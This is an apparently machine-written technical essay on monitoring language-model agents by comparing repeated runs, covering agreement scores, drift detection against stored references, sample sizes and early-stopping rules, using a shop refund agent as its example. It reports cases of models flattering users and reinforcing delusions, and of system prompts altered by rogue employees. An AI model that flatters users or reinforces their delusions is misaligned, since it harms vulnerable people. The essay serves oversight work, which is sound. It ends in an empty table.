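# Agreement between repeated runs as a black-box test of whether a language-model agent is behaving as expected

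## Agreement between repeated runs and what counts as a departure

Agreement between repeated runs measures how often an AI agent does the same thing when given the same task several times. An agent here is a language model that works in steps, calling tools such as an order database or a payment system and reading their results, until it finishes a task. Language models pick their words partly at random, so two runs of the same task can end differently. How much the outcomes vary gives some evidence about whether the agent is right on that task and, if someone has kept earlier results, about whether it still behaves as it used to.

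Suppose a customer tells an online shop's customer-service agent that a kettle arrived broken and asks for the money back. The agent looks up the order, reads the returns policy, and either issues a refund or escalates the case to an employee. A run is one complete, independent execution, from the customer's message to the final action. For a plain question with no tools involved, a run is one sampled answer. Suppose the shop replays the message a thousand times against a copy of its systems, and about 900 runs end in a refund and 100 in an escalation. The underlying probabilities, roughly 0.9 and 0.1, are the agent's output distribution on that message.

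The shop probably rents the underlying model from a provider and has only black-box access. It can send inputs and read outputs, but it can't see the model's weights, internal activations or token probabilities (the numbers a model assigns to each candidate for the next piece of text). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) likewise classes access to sampling probabilities as "grey-box". The shop therefore can't look up the 0.9 and has to estimate it by running the agent repeatedly. The simplest summary of the results is the agreement score, which is the share of runs on one input that fall in the most common answer class. An answer class is a group of outputs that count as the same action despite different wording. Nine refunds in ten runs give a score of 0.9.

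### Where the idea comes from

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used repeated sampling to improve models' answers, not to monitor them. They prompted models to write out their reasoning, sampled 40 chains of reasoning per question, and kept the most frequent final answer. One question was how far a cyclist travelled between two stops on a 60-mile trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. When the model chose the most likely next word at every step, it answered 40 miles. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25 miles, through different reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, keeping the most frequent answer raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%.

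Wang and colleagues' explanation was that correct chains of reasoning, however varied, tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones. They also found that the share of samples giving the most common answer correlated strongly with accuracy, and they suggested treating a low share as a sign that the model is unsure. Later work makes this share its main output. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) applies it to agents that search and retrieve documents in several steps. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents* (Mouzouni, 2026) uses it in a rule for deciding whether to deploy a system. Some mistakes recur across samples, however, and Mouzouni points out that if the most common answer is wrong, further samples only make it look more certain.

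### Three things an operator may want to detect

An operator who suspects that "something is off" with the refund agent could have different problems in mind, and these problems require different comparisons.

Comparing the current runs on a single message, which measures self-agreement, can help detect a wrong output, such as a refund for a kettle that the customer bought elsewhere. Self-agreement is better at revealing errors than at ruling them out. If only one action is correct and the runs split evenly, at least half of them are wrong. If all ten runs agree, they could all be right or all be wrong. Turning the self-agreement score into a gate, a rule that accepts an output or passes it on for review, therefore requires some answers that people have checked. Conformal calibration is one way to set the threshold from those answers.

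A departure can also come from an unusual input. For example, a customer might write in two languages about an order that the warehouse split into three parcels and partly lost. The agent hasn't changed since yesterday, so we compare this message with ordinary messages, or its agreement score with theirs. A score of 0.6 stands out if 95 of 100 ordinary messages score above 0.8. The agreement score is a fairly weak detector of unusual inputs, since an agent can handle a bizarre request the same way ten times in a row.

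The agent may also have changed. To test for this, the operator keeps the input fixed and compares today's runs with stored runs on the same messages. A reference is a set of stored runs, or scores computed from them, that records the behaviour regarded as expected. Agreement with the reference is how closely the current runs match it.

Such changes do happen without notice. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on X. It also cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that degraded its Claude models for weeks before anyone found them and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

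An agent's behaviour can change even when the model does not. In spring 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Willison (2026), summarising the company's postmortem, traced the problem to three faults in the harness, the software around the model. One bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. LeadDev describes another fault, a system prompt that limited responses between tool calls to 25 words and measurably reduced coding quality until Anthropic withdrew it four days later. Comparing runs tests the model, prompt, tools and memory together, which is what an operator wants, but it does not show which of them changed.

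### The 90/10 reversal

Suppose the reference for the broken-kettle message shows refunds in 90% of runs and escalations in 10%. The provider then updates something, and the agent now escalates in 90% of runs and refunds in 10%. Most customers who send this message would now get an escalation instead of a refund, but the agreement score is still 0.9.

Entropy, a common alternative that measures in bits how unpredictable the outcome is, also misses the change. It is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, about 0.47 bits, both before and after, because swapping the two probabilities only reorders the terms. Total variation distance detects the change because it compares the two distributions outcome by outcome. It is half the sum of the absolute differences, here ½(|0.9 − 0.1| + |0.1 − 0.9|) = 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1.

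If the agent instead changes to an even split, the agreement score falls to 0.5 and the entropy rises to 1 bit, so anyone watching self-agreement would notice. The distance from the reference is only 0.4, half that of the previous change, which self-agreement did not detect.

The agreement score and the entropy depend only on the list of frequencies, not on which action has which frequency. A change that merely relabels the outcomes therefore affects neither measure, and even a million runs would not reveal it. Comparing the frequency of each action with a reference can reveal the change if the comparison is made separately for each message, but a comparison of overall rates can miss it. For example, if an agent that always refunded broken kettles and always escalated lost parcels swapped the two actions, the shop's overall refund rate on an even mix of such messages would stay at 50%.

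Something similar happened to GPT-4. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions whether given numbers were prime, and accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that an early version of the study had tested only primes. Its test on composite numbers suggested that the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite", which would mean that the default answer had changed with little loss of competence.

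Chen and colleagues and the essay still differ about the March model. With composites added, Chen and colleagues found that it classified most primes and most composites correctly. But they drew their composites at random, so many were even or multiples of five, while the essay excluded composites with any factor below 30. That probably explains much of the difference. Both accounts agree that the June model called almost every number composite, and a model that does this will give very consistent answers across repeated runs.

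*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports a starker reversal in how ChatGPT-5 responds to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In August 2025 the model showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour (flattery, reinforcing the delusion) as positive behaviour (pushing back, referring the user to help). In early October, under the same API name, it showed roughly ten times as much positive behaviour as negative. The August conversations came from an earlier benchmark and the October ones from a new set of tests, but ChatGPT-4o stayed roughly level across both, which makes the change of set-up a less likely explanation. The figures are average intensities per turn, not shares of runs, so the case is similar to the 90/10 example but not an instance of it.

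### Telling a change from ordinary variation

An unchanged agent also departs from its own record. If it gives a refund in 90% of runs on the kettle message, a stored run and a new run differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. After the reversal, when the refund rate is 10%, a new run differs from the stored one 82% of the time.

This matters for statistics that count how often two versions differ, which several works use. Chen and colleagues report "mismatch", which is how often two versions give different answers to the same prompt. On a task of counting happy numbers, they found that 67.6% of GPT-4's answers changed between March and June. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, defines drift as the share of requests on which consecutive versions choose a different outcome, such as answering, abstaining or escalating. For the refund agent, that share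 would be well above zero even without an update.

So the raw figure needs a floor under it. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) counts a difference as drift only when it exceeds the variation across independent runs of the original agent. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measures that floor with a null test, which compares two independent samples of the same model. Kaplan also notes that the GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 study reported how often a version disagreed with itself when asked again, 2.8% and 7.0%. Next to those figures a mismatch of 67.6% is hard to put down to chance, even allowing for differences between tasks. (Readers of this literature should watch the word "drift". *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) uses "baseline behavioural drift" for the ordinary spread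 of repeated identical prompts, where nothing has changed.)

Chauvin and colleagues treat the question "has the model changed?" as a hypothesis test. The false-alarm rate is the probability of raising an alarm when nothing relevant has changed, and power is the probability of raising one when a given change has occurred. Suppose the shop runs the kettle message ten times and raises an alarm if fewer than seven runs end in a refund. If the agent still refunds 90% of the time, the test gives a false alarm 1.3% of the time. If the refund rate has fallen to 50%, the test raises an alarm 83% of the time, but if it has fallen only to 80%, the test does so just 12% of the time. A figure for power is therefore informative only if the change it refers to is specified.

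The table sets that rule beside one that uses self-agreement alone.

| Share of runs that now end in a refund | Alarm if fewer than 7 of 10 runs refund | Alarm if the largest answer class holds fewer than 7 of 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (unchanged) | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 12% | 12% |
| 50% | 83% | 66% |
| 10% (reversed) | over 99.9% | 1.3% |

The self-agreement rule raises an alarm exactly as often after the reversal as it does when nothing has happened, so it has no useful power to detect the reversal.

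These percentages assume that the runs are independent of one another. Many of the guarantees in this field need only a weaker condition called exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the data does not change their joint distribution. For the ten runs, every ordering of the same outcomes must be equally likely. Suppose the shop tests on its live payment system. The first run refunds the kettle, and the nine that follow find the order already refunded and escalate. The refund always comes first, so the outcomes are not exchangeable. Mehta warns of the same problem with databases that earlier runs modify, and avoided it by using separate API calls and a fixed collection of documents. Exchangeability also helps with detecting change. If the agent has not changed, stored and new runs on one message are exchangeable with each other, so a test against a reference can shuffle the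 labels "old" and "new" to estimate how large a difference chance alone produces.

AUROC measures how well a score picks out failures. It is the probability that the score ranks a random failure as more suspect than a random success, so 0.5 is chance. Suppose two messages that the agent handled wrongly have agreement scores of 0.5 and 0.8, and two that it handled correctly have 0.7 and 0.9. The failure has the lower score in three of the four possible failure-success pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Mehta reports values from 0.62 to 0.78 for the best measure of consistency on each of four models, which is clearly better than guessing but far from reliable.

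### What a reference records

In practice, a reference is a file of test results. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends sorting test items by the kind of risk they represent, running each item several times, and storing the results with the versions of the prompt and the model. The shop might use fifty customer messages and run each one ten or twenty times. The file should also record the state of the tools, since a new returns policy in the database can change the agent's behaviour just as a new model can.

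The distribution in that file is "expected" only in the sense that the agent used to produce it. If the policy had always required escalation for kettles, the 90% of runs that ended in a refund were errors that cost the shop money. The reversal would then be a correction, but it would still trigger an alarm based on the reference. Similarly, in the ChatGPT-5 case, a tester who had stored the August conversations as a reference would have received a strong alarm in October because the model had become less inclined to reinforce delusions. *RADE* therefore treats a difference between versions as a reason to inspect the affected requests, not as a failure in itself.

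The opposite case is harder to notice because it raises no alarm. If an agent wrongly refunded kettles when the shop recorded the reference runs and still does so today, its behaviour matches the reference. If the shop wants the reference to represent good behaviour, someone has to check the stored runs against the returns policy before the shop relies on them.

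## Drawing runs, grouping equivalent outputs and scoring agreement

The shop follows the same procedure to record a reference as to check today's agent on a single message. It runs the agent several times, sorts the outputs into answer classes and computes a score from the counts. Mistakes are possible at every step, and several common ones make the agent look more consistent than it is.

### Independent runs

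Each run should start from the same state, with no information from the other runs. A live payment system breaks this condition, as we saw, and an agent's long-term memory can too. Suppose the agent saves a note in the first run that this customer should get a refund, then reads the note and follows it in the next nine. The score is then 1.0, although the agent made the decision only once. The shop therefore has to restore the database, clear the memory and open a new session before every run.

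Providers may cache prompts even when calls are separate and documents are fixed, as in Mehta's experiments. Mehta expects this to change the speed of a response but not its content. A cache of complete responses is more dangerous, because anyone who leaves it on while drawing new runs will get copies of one output. Mouzouni sensibly uses such a cache to rerun the analysis at no cost, storing every response on disk.

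Milder dependence is harder to spot. Mouzouni lists three possible sources: a model update halfway through the sampling, a grouping step that is itself random, and effects of the way providers process requests in batches. To see what it costs, code each run as 1 if it ends in a refund and 0 if it doesn't, and let r be the correlation between any two runs. If one run has variance v, the refund share over K independent runs has variance v/K. With correlation it has variance (v/K)(1 + (K − 1)r), because every run also shares some variation with the K − 1 others. That is the variance we would get from

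K_eff = K / (1 + (K − 1)r)

independent runs. Ten runs with r = 0.2 are therefore worth 10/2.8, or about 3.6. Extra runs don't help much either, since at this correlation no number of them is worth more than 1/r = 5.

Mouzouni also puts K_eff into an exponential bound on the chance that the majority is wrong, but this step is only a rule of thumb. Suppose an agent is right in 90% of runs, and a faulty cache makes all runs identical on 5% of occasions, so that r = 0.05. With very many runs, the adjusted bound on the chance of a wrong majority is 0.17%, but the cache alone makes the majority wrong 0.5% of the time (5% of occasions, times the 10% chance that the copied run is wrong).

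### Temperature and endpoint settings

Temperature controls how evenly a model spreads probability across candidate tokens. The software divides each token's raw score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities, so a low temperature favours the most likely token and a high one gives the others more of a chance. A top-p of 0.95 limits the draw to the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability.

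Setting a nonzero temperature doesn't guarantee that runs will vary. When Mehta ran Gemini 3 Pro at temperature 0.7, more than 99% of runs produced identical action sequences. Mehta concluded that the cloud endpoint did not fully apply the temperature unless the request also set top-p below 1. Lowering top-p normally reduces variety, but with top-p at 0.95 the model averaged 3.2 distinct sequences in ten runs. The first results would have made Gemini the most consistent of Mehta's four models, when it was actually the second most variable. A few trial runs on a request with many acceptable answers, such as naming any city, would catch this kind of fault before anyone mistakes a perfect score for consistent behavior.

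Mehta also ran 20 questions five times each at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 0.7. Between temperatures 0 and 0.7, the average number of distinct action sequences rose from 1.0 to 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 1.0 to 2.2 for Gemini 3 Pro, while accuracy changed by at most two percentage points for any of the four models. GPT-4o, which Mehta tested separately, was nine points more accurate at temperature 0. Runs sometimes differed even at temperature 0, where Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3 sequences and GPT-5 averaged 1.4. An agreement score therefore depends on the settings as well as the model, and a threshold chosen at 0.3 may not suit the same model at 0.7.

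Users of some recent commercial models can't choose the temperature. According to LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests on to many providers, Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any temperature or top-p other than the default. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the service accepts these settings for Claude 5 Sonnet but ignores them. A tester could therefore record "temperature 0.2" in the reference file when the model had not used that setting. Anthropic also lets Fable 5.1 decide when and how much to think before it answers, and users can't switch this off. Mouzouni could set the temperature to 0.7 for GPT-4.1 and for two models with downloadable weights, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Small.

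Being unable to set the temperature is a fairly small loss for monitoring, because the shop wants to know how the agent behaves with the settings that customers get, and those are now the defaults. But the shop can no longer raise the temperature to bring out near-ties, or compare its results directly with those published at a temperature of 0.7.

### Grouping outputs into answer classes

"Refund issued", "I've sent your $40 back" and "Your money is on its way" should count as the same outcome. Software that compares the raw text would count them as three different answers and report total disagreement. Mouzouni describes three ways of grouping outputs.

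Exact parsing works wherever the answer has a fixed form. A program extracts the number, date, option letter or label and rewrites it in a standard format, so that "42" and "42.0" match. This takes little compute and gives the same result every time. Mouzouni puts outputs that the parser can't read into a single class called INVALID, so ten runs that fail in ten different ways would get a perfect agreement score of 1.0. Reporting parse failures separately is safer.

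For free text, software can convert each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other. It then links any two outputs whose similarity exceeds a threshold and treats each connected group as a class. If A is linked to B and B to C, all three fall into the same class, even if A and C are not similar. Outputs that contradict each other, such as "the refund is approved" and "the refund is not approved", can also have similar embeddings because they are about the same subject.

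The third option is to have a language model reduce each output to its core answer, or decide whether two outputs mean the same thing. The model can handle negation and paraphrase, but it makes mistakes, and Mouzouni recommends checking a sample of its results by hand. Cohorte AI, Mouzouni's company, offers this kind of grouping in its TrustGate software and separates it from a judge that labels answers correct or incorrect. Such a judge puts two different wrong answers in the same class, so its counts don't measure whether the agent gives the same answer each time.

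Over-merging puts different answers into one class and raises the agreement score. If the grouping step ignores amounts, five refunds of $40 and five of $400 count as perfect agreement. Under-merging splits one answer into several classes and lowers the score. It can also change which answer ranks first. Suppose the right answer has six wordings, each with a probability of 10%, and a single wrong answer has the remaining 40%. Without grouping, the wrong answer ranks first even though the right one has a total probability of 60%. Mehta ran into a related problem when the rule for matching outputs to the answer key marked "Pasek and Paul" as wrong because the key had "Pasek & Paul".

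Mouzouni measured the benefit of grouping by comparing the average set size with and without it. Set size is the number of top-ranked answers the method has to return when it aims to include an acceptable one 90% of the time. Grouping cut the average from 1.81 to 1.10 (39%) on a film-recommendation task from the BigBench collection, and from 1.41 to 1.11 (21%) on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Both tasks offer a fixed list of options, so the grouping step only had to recognise which option the model meant. The one free-text task, TruthfulQA, showed no change because a judge had already labelled its outputs correct or incorrect. The experiment is therefore good evidence for parsing multiple-choice answers properly, but it provides no evidence about embedding clusters.

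Anyone who uses those clusters needs to test them on their own outputs. Mouzouni suggests resampling the answers and regrouping them, shifting the similarity threshold slightly to see whether the winning class changes, and reading a random sample of classes to find answers that were wrongly grouped together or separated.

### What to compare in an agent's run

An agent produces more than an answer, so the shop also has to decide which part of each run to group. Here are ten runs on the broken-kettle message.

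| Number of runs | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 4 | Looked up the order, read the policy, refunded $40 |
| 2 | Looked up the order, refunded $40 |
| 1 | Looked up the order, read the policy, refunded $45 |
| 2 | Looked up the order, read the policy, escalated |
| 1 | Looked up the order, read the policy, asked for a photo |

Seven runs agree if we compare only the final action, which is a refund. If we compare the last tool call and its arguments, six agree, because one refund was for the wrong amount. If we compare the whole sequence of actions, the largest class has four runs, because two of those six issued the refund without reading the returns policy.

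The right choice depends on which errors would hurt the shop. The customer notices the final actions, but the $45 refund is visible only in the arguments and the skipped policy only in the sequence. For agents built from several components, Cohorte AI recommends testing each component on its own output, such as the document IDs a search step returns or the standardised text of a database query.

Matching whole sequences of steps becomes impractical for long tasks. An agent that takes its usual step 95% of the time, independently at each of 20 steps, completes its usual sequence in only 36% of runs. Many of the differences would be harmless, such as reading the policy before looking up the order. Mehta compared how much the number of steps varied, instead of matching sequences, on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks where the average run took between 10.5 and 81.8 steps depending on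 the model.

### Five scores for the same ten runs

Once the outputs are grouped into classes, five measures are commonly used: the agreement score, entropy, the margin, the number of distinct classes and pairwise agreement. The first two were introduced earlier. The margin is the agreement score minus the share of runs in the second-largest class. Pairwise agreement is the share of all pairs of runs in which both fall in the same class.

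| Measure | Final action (7, 2, 1) | Last call with arguments (6, 2, 1, 1) | Action sequence (4, 2, 2, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement score | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Margin | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Entropy | 1.16 bits | 1.57 bits | 2.12 bits |
| Distinct classes | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Pairwise agreement | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

The numbers in brackets are the class sizes. Ten runs form 45 pairs. For the final action, the seven refunds make 21 matching pairs and the two escalations make one, so pairwise agreement is 22/45, or 0.49. The entropy for the same column is −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 1.16 bits.

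All five measures rank the three columns in the same order, but they can rank other cases differently. For example, ten runs might split evenly between two answers, or one answer might get five runs and five other answers one each. The agreement score is 0.5 in both cases. The margin is 0 for the even split and 0.4 for the scattered answers, which suggests that the scattered case has the clearer winner. Entropy, however, is lower for the even split, at 1 bit compared with 2.16 bits, so the even split is the more consistent case by that measure. The margin is more useful for judging whether the leading answer would keep its lead, and entropy or pairwise agreement for judging how predictable the next run is.

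Counting distinct classes is the crudest of the five. It gives 2 for both a nine-to-one split and a five-to-five split. The count also tends to grow with the number of runs, because each additional run can produce a new class. In Mehta's data, Llama averaged 4.2 distinct sequences over ten runs of each question, and 3.3 over five runs on a smaller set of questions at the same temperature.

### How many runs are enough

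The agreement score is biased upward because it is the share of whichever answer came up most often in the runs. Suppose two answers are equally likely and the shop makes three runs. All three agree a quarter of the time, for a score of 1, and otherwise they split two to one, for a score of 2/3. The average score is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅔ = 0.75, although each answer has a true probability of 0.5. The average falls to 0.62 with ten runs and 0.59 with twenty.

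This bias matters for any comparison over time. If a shop stored twenty runs per message and now checks with three, the agent will seem to have become more consistent. The shop can avoid this by using the same number of runs both times or by switching to pairwise agreement, which doesn't have this bias. In the three-run example, pairwise agreement averages ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅓ = 0.5, which is exactly the probability that two runs agree.

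Random error comes on top of the bias. For one answer chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that the observed share over K independent runs misses the true probability by ε or more with probability at most 2exp(−2Kε²). Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln 40 / (2K)).

The margin of error is 0.30 for twenty runs, 0.43 for ten and 0.78 for three. A margin of 0.78 is almost useless for a quantity between 0 and 1. The inequality is conservative because it must hold for every possible probability. If all ten runs end in a refund, it gives a lower bound of 0.57 on the true refund rate, while an exact binomial interval gives 0.69.

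Mehta's Proposition 1 states the same margin for the agreement score itself, but the proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to a fixed answer, the one with the highest true probability. The most common answer in the sample always has at least as large a share as that answer, so the proof shows that the score is unlikely to be far below the true value, but not that it is unlikely to be far above it. Overestimation is the main concern, and Mehta's conclusion that a high observed score implies a high true one depends on ruling it out.

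With only two possible answers the problem doesn't arise, because their shares add up to 1 and so both estimates are off by the same amount. With more than two, we can apply the inequality to each answer and add up the chances of failure. For five possible answers, this widens the ten-run margin from 0.43 to 0.51. Mehta's statement may well be true as it stands, given how loose the inequality is, but the published proof doesn't establish it.

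Often the shop only needs to know which answer is most common, which can take fewer runs than estimating that answer's share. An answer with probability p above one half can lose the vote only if it appears in half or fewer of the K runs, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of that to exp(−2K(p − ½)²). To identify an answer with 70% probability at 99% confidence, Mouzouni asks for ln(100)/(2 × 0.2²) = 57.6 runs, rounded up to 58. An exact binomial calculation reduces this to 31. With ten runs, the 70% answer is strictly ahead of a single rival 85% of the time.

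When no answer has a majority, the number of runs needed to identify the most likely answer depends on its lead over the runner-up. *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) bounds the chance of picking the wrong leader by (m − 1)exp(−Kd²/2), where K is the number of runs, m is the number of possible answers and d is the gap in probability between the true leader and its closest rival. If one answer has a probability of 40% and three others have 20% each, 99% confidence takes 286 runs by this formula, or 164 by the tightest of the paper's alternatives. The guarantee covers only which answer the model is most likely to give, and that answer can be wrong.

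Many questions are easier than these. When Mouzouni doubled the number of runs from ten to twenty, the share of questions on which GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong stayed at 4.6% on GSM8K and fell from 20.4% to 20.0% on MMLU. Ten runs are a reasonable default for finding the most common answer on such tasks, but they are too few to tell a true share of 0.9 from one of 0.7 on a single message.

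### Stopping early

If the first eight runs agree, paying for twelve more seems wasteful. But a shop that checks the result after every run gives chance many opportunities to produce a convincing lead, so a stopping rule has to be stricter than a single test. Mouzouni's Theorem 9.1 stops at the first run k where the margin between the top two answers exceeds

√(2 ln(2Ck²/δ) / k).

Here C is the number of answer classes and δ is the accepted chance of error. The k² inside the logarithm corrects for repeated checking. Mouzouni reports that with δ = 0.05 and a limit of 20 runs, the average number of runs under this rule ranged from 9.67 to 11.05 across five benchmarks, 45–52% below the limit.

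As written, the rule could never save a run, so the formula can't have produced those averages. A margin is never larger than 1, but with a single answer class the threshold is 1.29 at run 10 and still 1.004 at run 19. It first drops below 1 at run 20, where it is 0.984. With two classes it stays above 1 until run 21, which is past the limit.

The paper contains no explanation, but the documentation for Mouzouni's software suggests one. Cohorte AI's *Concepts* describes a different rule, under which sampling stops when the leading answer's share minus √(ln(2/δ)/(2k)) exceeds 0.5. With δ = 0.05, sampling stops at run 8 if all the answers match and at run 12 if one differs. If 85% of questions stopped at run 8 and the rest reached the limit of 20, the average would be 9.8 runs, close to the published figures. The experiments probably used this simpler rule, although the paper's code was private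 during review.

The simpler rule has no term for repeated checking, so the proof of Theorem 9.1 doesn't cover it, but Hoeffding's inequality is loose enough to make up for this over a short series of runs. If two answers are equally likely, the rule wrongly identifies one as the majority within 20 runs 1.8% of the time, below the nominal 5%. Without a limit on the number of runs, it would eventually make this error with certainty.

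The advertised savings also depend on the baseline. Mouzouni measures them against 20 runs, but the paper's main results use a fixed ten, which cost about the same as early stopping. The estimated bill for GPT-4.1 falls by only a quarter, from $168 to $125. The software's package page advertises about 50% fewer requests with a maximum of ten runs per question, but a rule that never stops before run 8 can save at most 20% with that maximum. The documentation also claims that easy questions stop after three to five runs. This contradicts its own formula, which gives a lower limit of only 0.39 after five unanimous runs.

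Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's stopping rule keeps its error rate even when the results are checked after every run. It works like a series of bets. Before each run, the procedure identifies the leading answer and the runner-up, and bets on the leader. A bet at 90%, for example, multiplies the money by 1.8 if the leader comes up and by 0.2 if the runner-up does. If the leader has no real advantage over the runner-up, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 times the starting amount is at most 5%. Six wins in a row at 90% multiply it by 34. The full procedure also bets against all the other answers combined, and stops only when both bets have won enough money.

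A shop with fifty test messages can also shift runs between messages. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes a Bayesian method that samples each item until its estimate is precise enough. The shop would then need only a few runs on the message that always ends in a refund and more on the one that splits between refund and escalation. But the upward bias in a score depends on the number of runs, so a shop using this method should compare messages by pairwise agreement, and only if the stopping rule did not depend on how well the runs agreed. For a reference that will be used for months, a fixed number of runs per message is simpler.

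## What disagreement between runs shows about multi-step agents

Mehta's main experiment tested whether agents that vary from run to run are also wrong more often. It used 200 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining two Wikipedia paragraphs that are mixed with eight irrelevant ones. The agent had three tools to search for titles, retrieve a paragraph and submit the answer. Four models each attempted every question ten times at temperature 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs.

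Mehta called a question consistent for a model if the model's ten runs on it followed at most two different action sequences, and inconsistent if they followed four or more. All four models were much more accurate on their consistent questions.

| Model | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, consistent | Accuracy, inconsistent | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.62 |
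| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 85.9% | 53.1% | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 82.3% | 64.7% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 86.5% | 41.2% | 0.78 |

The AUROC column shows how well variation between runs identifies the questions on which the most common answer was wrong. Mehta reports the measure that worked best for each model, which was the number of action sequences for Gemini and the entropy of the final answers for the other three. Choosing the measure on the same questions used to test it slightly inflates the results.

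Mehta's precision and recall figures imply that, for Gemini, an alarm set at the best threshold would have flagged 43 of the 200 questions, and the most common answer was wrong on 31 of them. For Claude, the best threshold would have flagged 88 questions, and the most common answer was wrong on only 21. A reviewer would have had to check 67 correct answers, and the alarm would still have missed 12 of the 33 errors.

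Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, found a similarly uneven pattern in agents that use tools over several turns, including in simulated retail, airline and telecom services. They compared one main run with three others, across five models and four sets of tasks. Agreement between runs was often the best predictor of success, but no method worked for every model and task set. The best measures of agreement were usually a separate model's judgment of whether two runs had reached the same outcome and the overlap between the sets of tools the runs had used.

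Asking the agent how sure it is would take less computation than running it again. Mehta tried this with Claude, GPT-5 and Llama on 100 of the questions, using one extra call after each run to get a rating from 0 to 100. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.55, against 0.65 to 0.74 for agreement on the same questions, and combining the two didn't help. Self-assessment worked better for Bouchard and Chauhan, and in most settings it was the best of their methods that need little computation. Their models could see the service's policy and the tool descriptions when judging the transcript, which may explain the difference.

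### Difficult questions explain part of the link

A hard question could make an agent both erratic and wrong. To check this, Mehta measured each question's difficulty by the four models' average accuracy on it. On the 132 easiest questions, Gemini was still 16.5 percentage points more accurate when it was consistent, Llama 11.2 points and GPT-5 6.8 points. For Claude the gap disappeared (−0.5 points).

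Treating difficulty as a continuous quantity gave the same result. The correlation between the number of action sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini and −0.16 for both GPT-5 and Llama, but 0.01 for Claude. According to the paper's abstract, the gap remains after controlling for difficulty, but this holds for three of the four models.

Mehta attributes Claude's result to a ceiling effect, since Claude got over 90% of the easy questions right whether it was consistent or not. Another possible explanation is that Claude's runs vary mainly because a question is hard. But the control for difficulty is rather harsh, because a quarter of the runs used to measure difficulty are the model's own. Adjusting for difficulty therefore also removes some of the link Mehta was testing.

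Even if disagreement between Claude's runs only marks hard messages, a shop can still use it to choose which cases to review, because Claude gets those messages wrong more often. But if the shop's messages are all about equally hard, disagreement may be of very little use.

### Why withholding answers beats voting

An agent that runs the same question three times can give the most common answer, or it can answer only when all three runs agree, and pass the question to a person otherwise.

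| Model | One run | Vote over three runs | Accuracy when all three agree | Share of tasks answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting adds 0 to 2 points. Even with ten runs it adds only 4.4 points for Llama, 2.0 for Claude and 0.9 for GPT-5, and it lowers Gemini's score by 0.4. Withholding looks far better for three of the models, but its accuracy is measured only on the questions the agent answered. Out of 1,000 questions, GPT-5 would get about 796 right and 204 wrong with single runs. With the unanimity rule it would answer 552, getting 486 right and 66 wrong. That removes two thirds of the wrong answers but leaves 448 questions for people to handle, about 315 of which voting would have got right.

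Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, explains why a good warning signal may not improve any answers. If a system replaces suspect answers, its accuracy changes by the share of answers that go from wrong to right, minus the share that go from right to wrong. If a score identifies every error but every replacement is also wrong, the AUROC is 1 and accuracy doesn't change. Sethi reports a similar result with a small model. Agreement across reworded prompts reached an AUROC of 0.990, but the controller using it changed no outcomes and made 4.32 times as many calls.

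Voting works only when the right answer is the most common one. Mehta argues that this is often not true of agents because a mistaken early search sends the rest of the run in the wrong direction, and other runs make the same mistake. Voting improved accuracy far more when Wang and colleagues introduced it for single questions. Mehta's explanation is plausible, but Mehta didn't test voting on single questions with these four models, and Wang and colleagues used older models and many more samples.

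Mehta also sorted the questions by whether the action sequences were consistent and whether the most common answer was right. The table shows how many of the 200 questions fell into each group. It leaves out questions with exactly three sequences, so the rows add up to fewer than 200.

| Model | Consistent, right | Consistent, wrong | Inconsistent, right | Inconsistent, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
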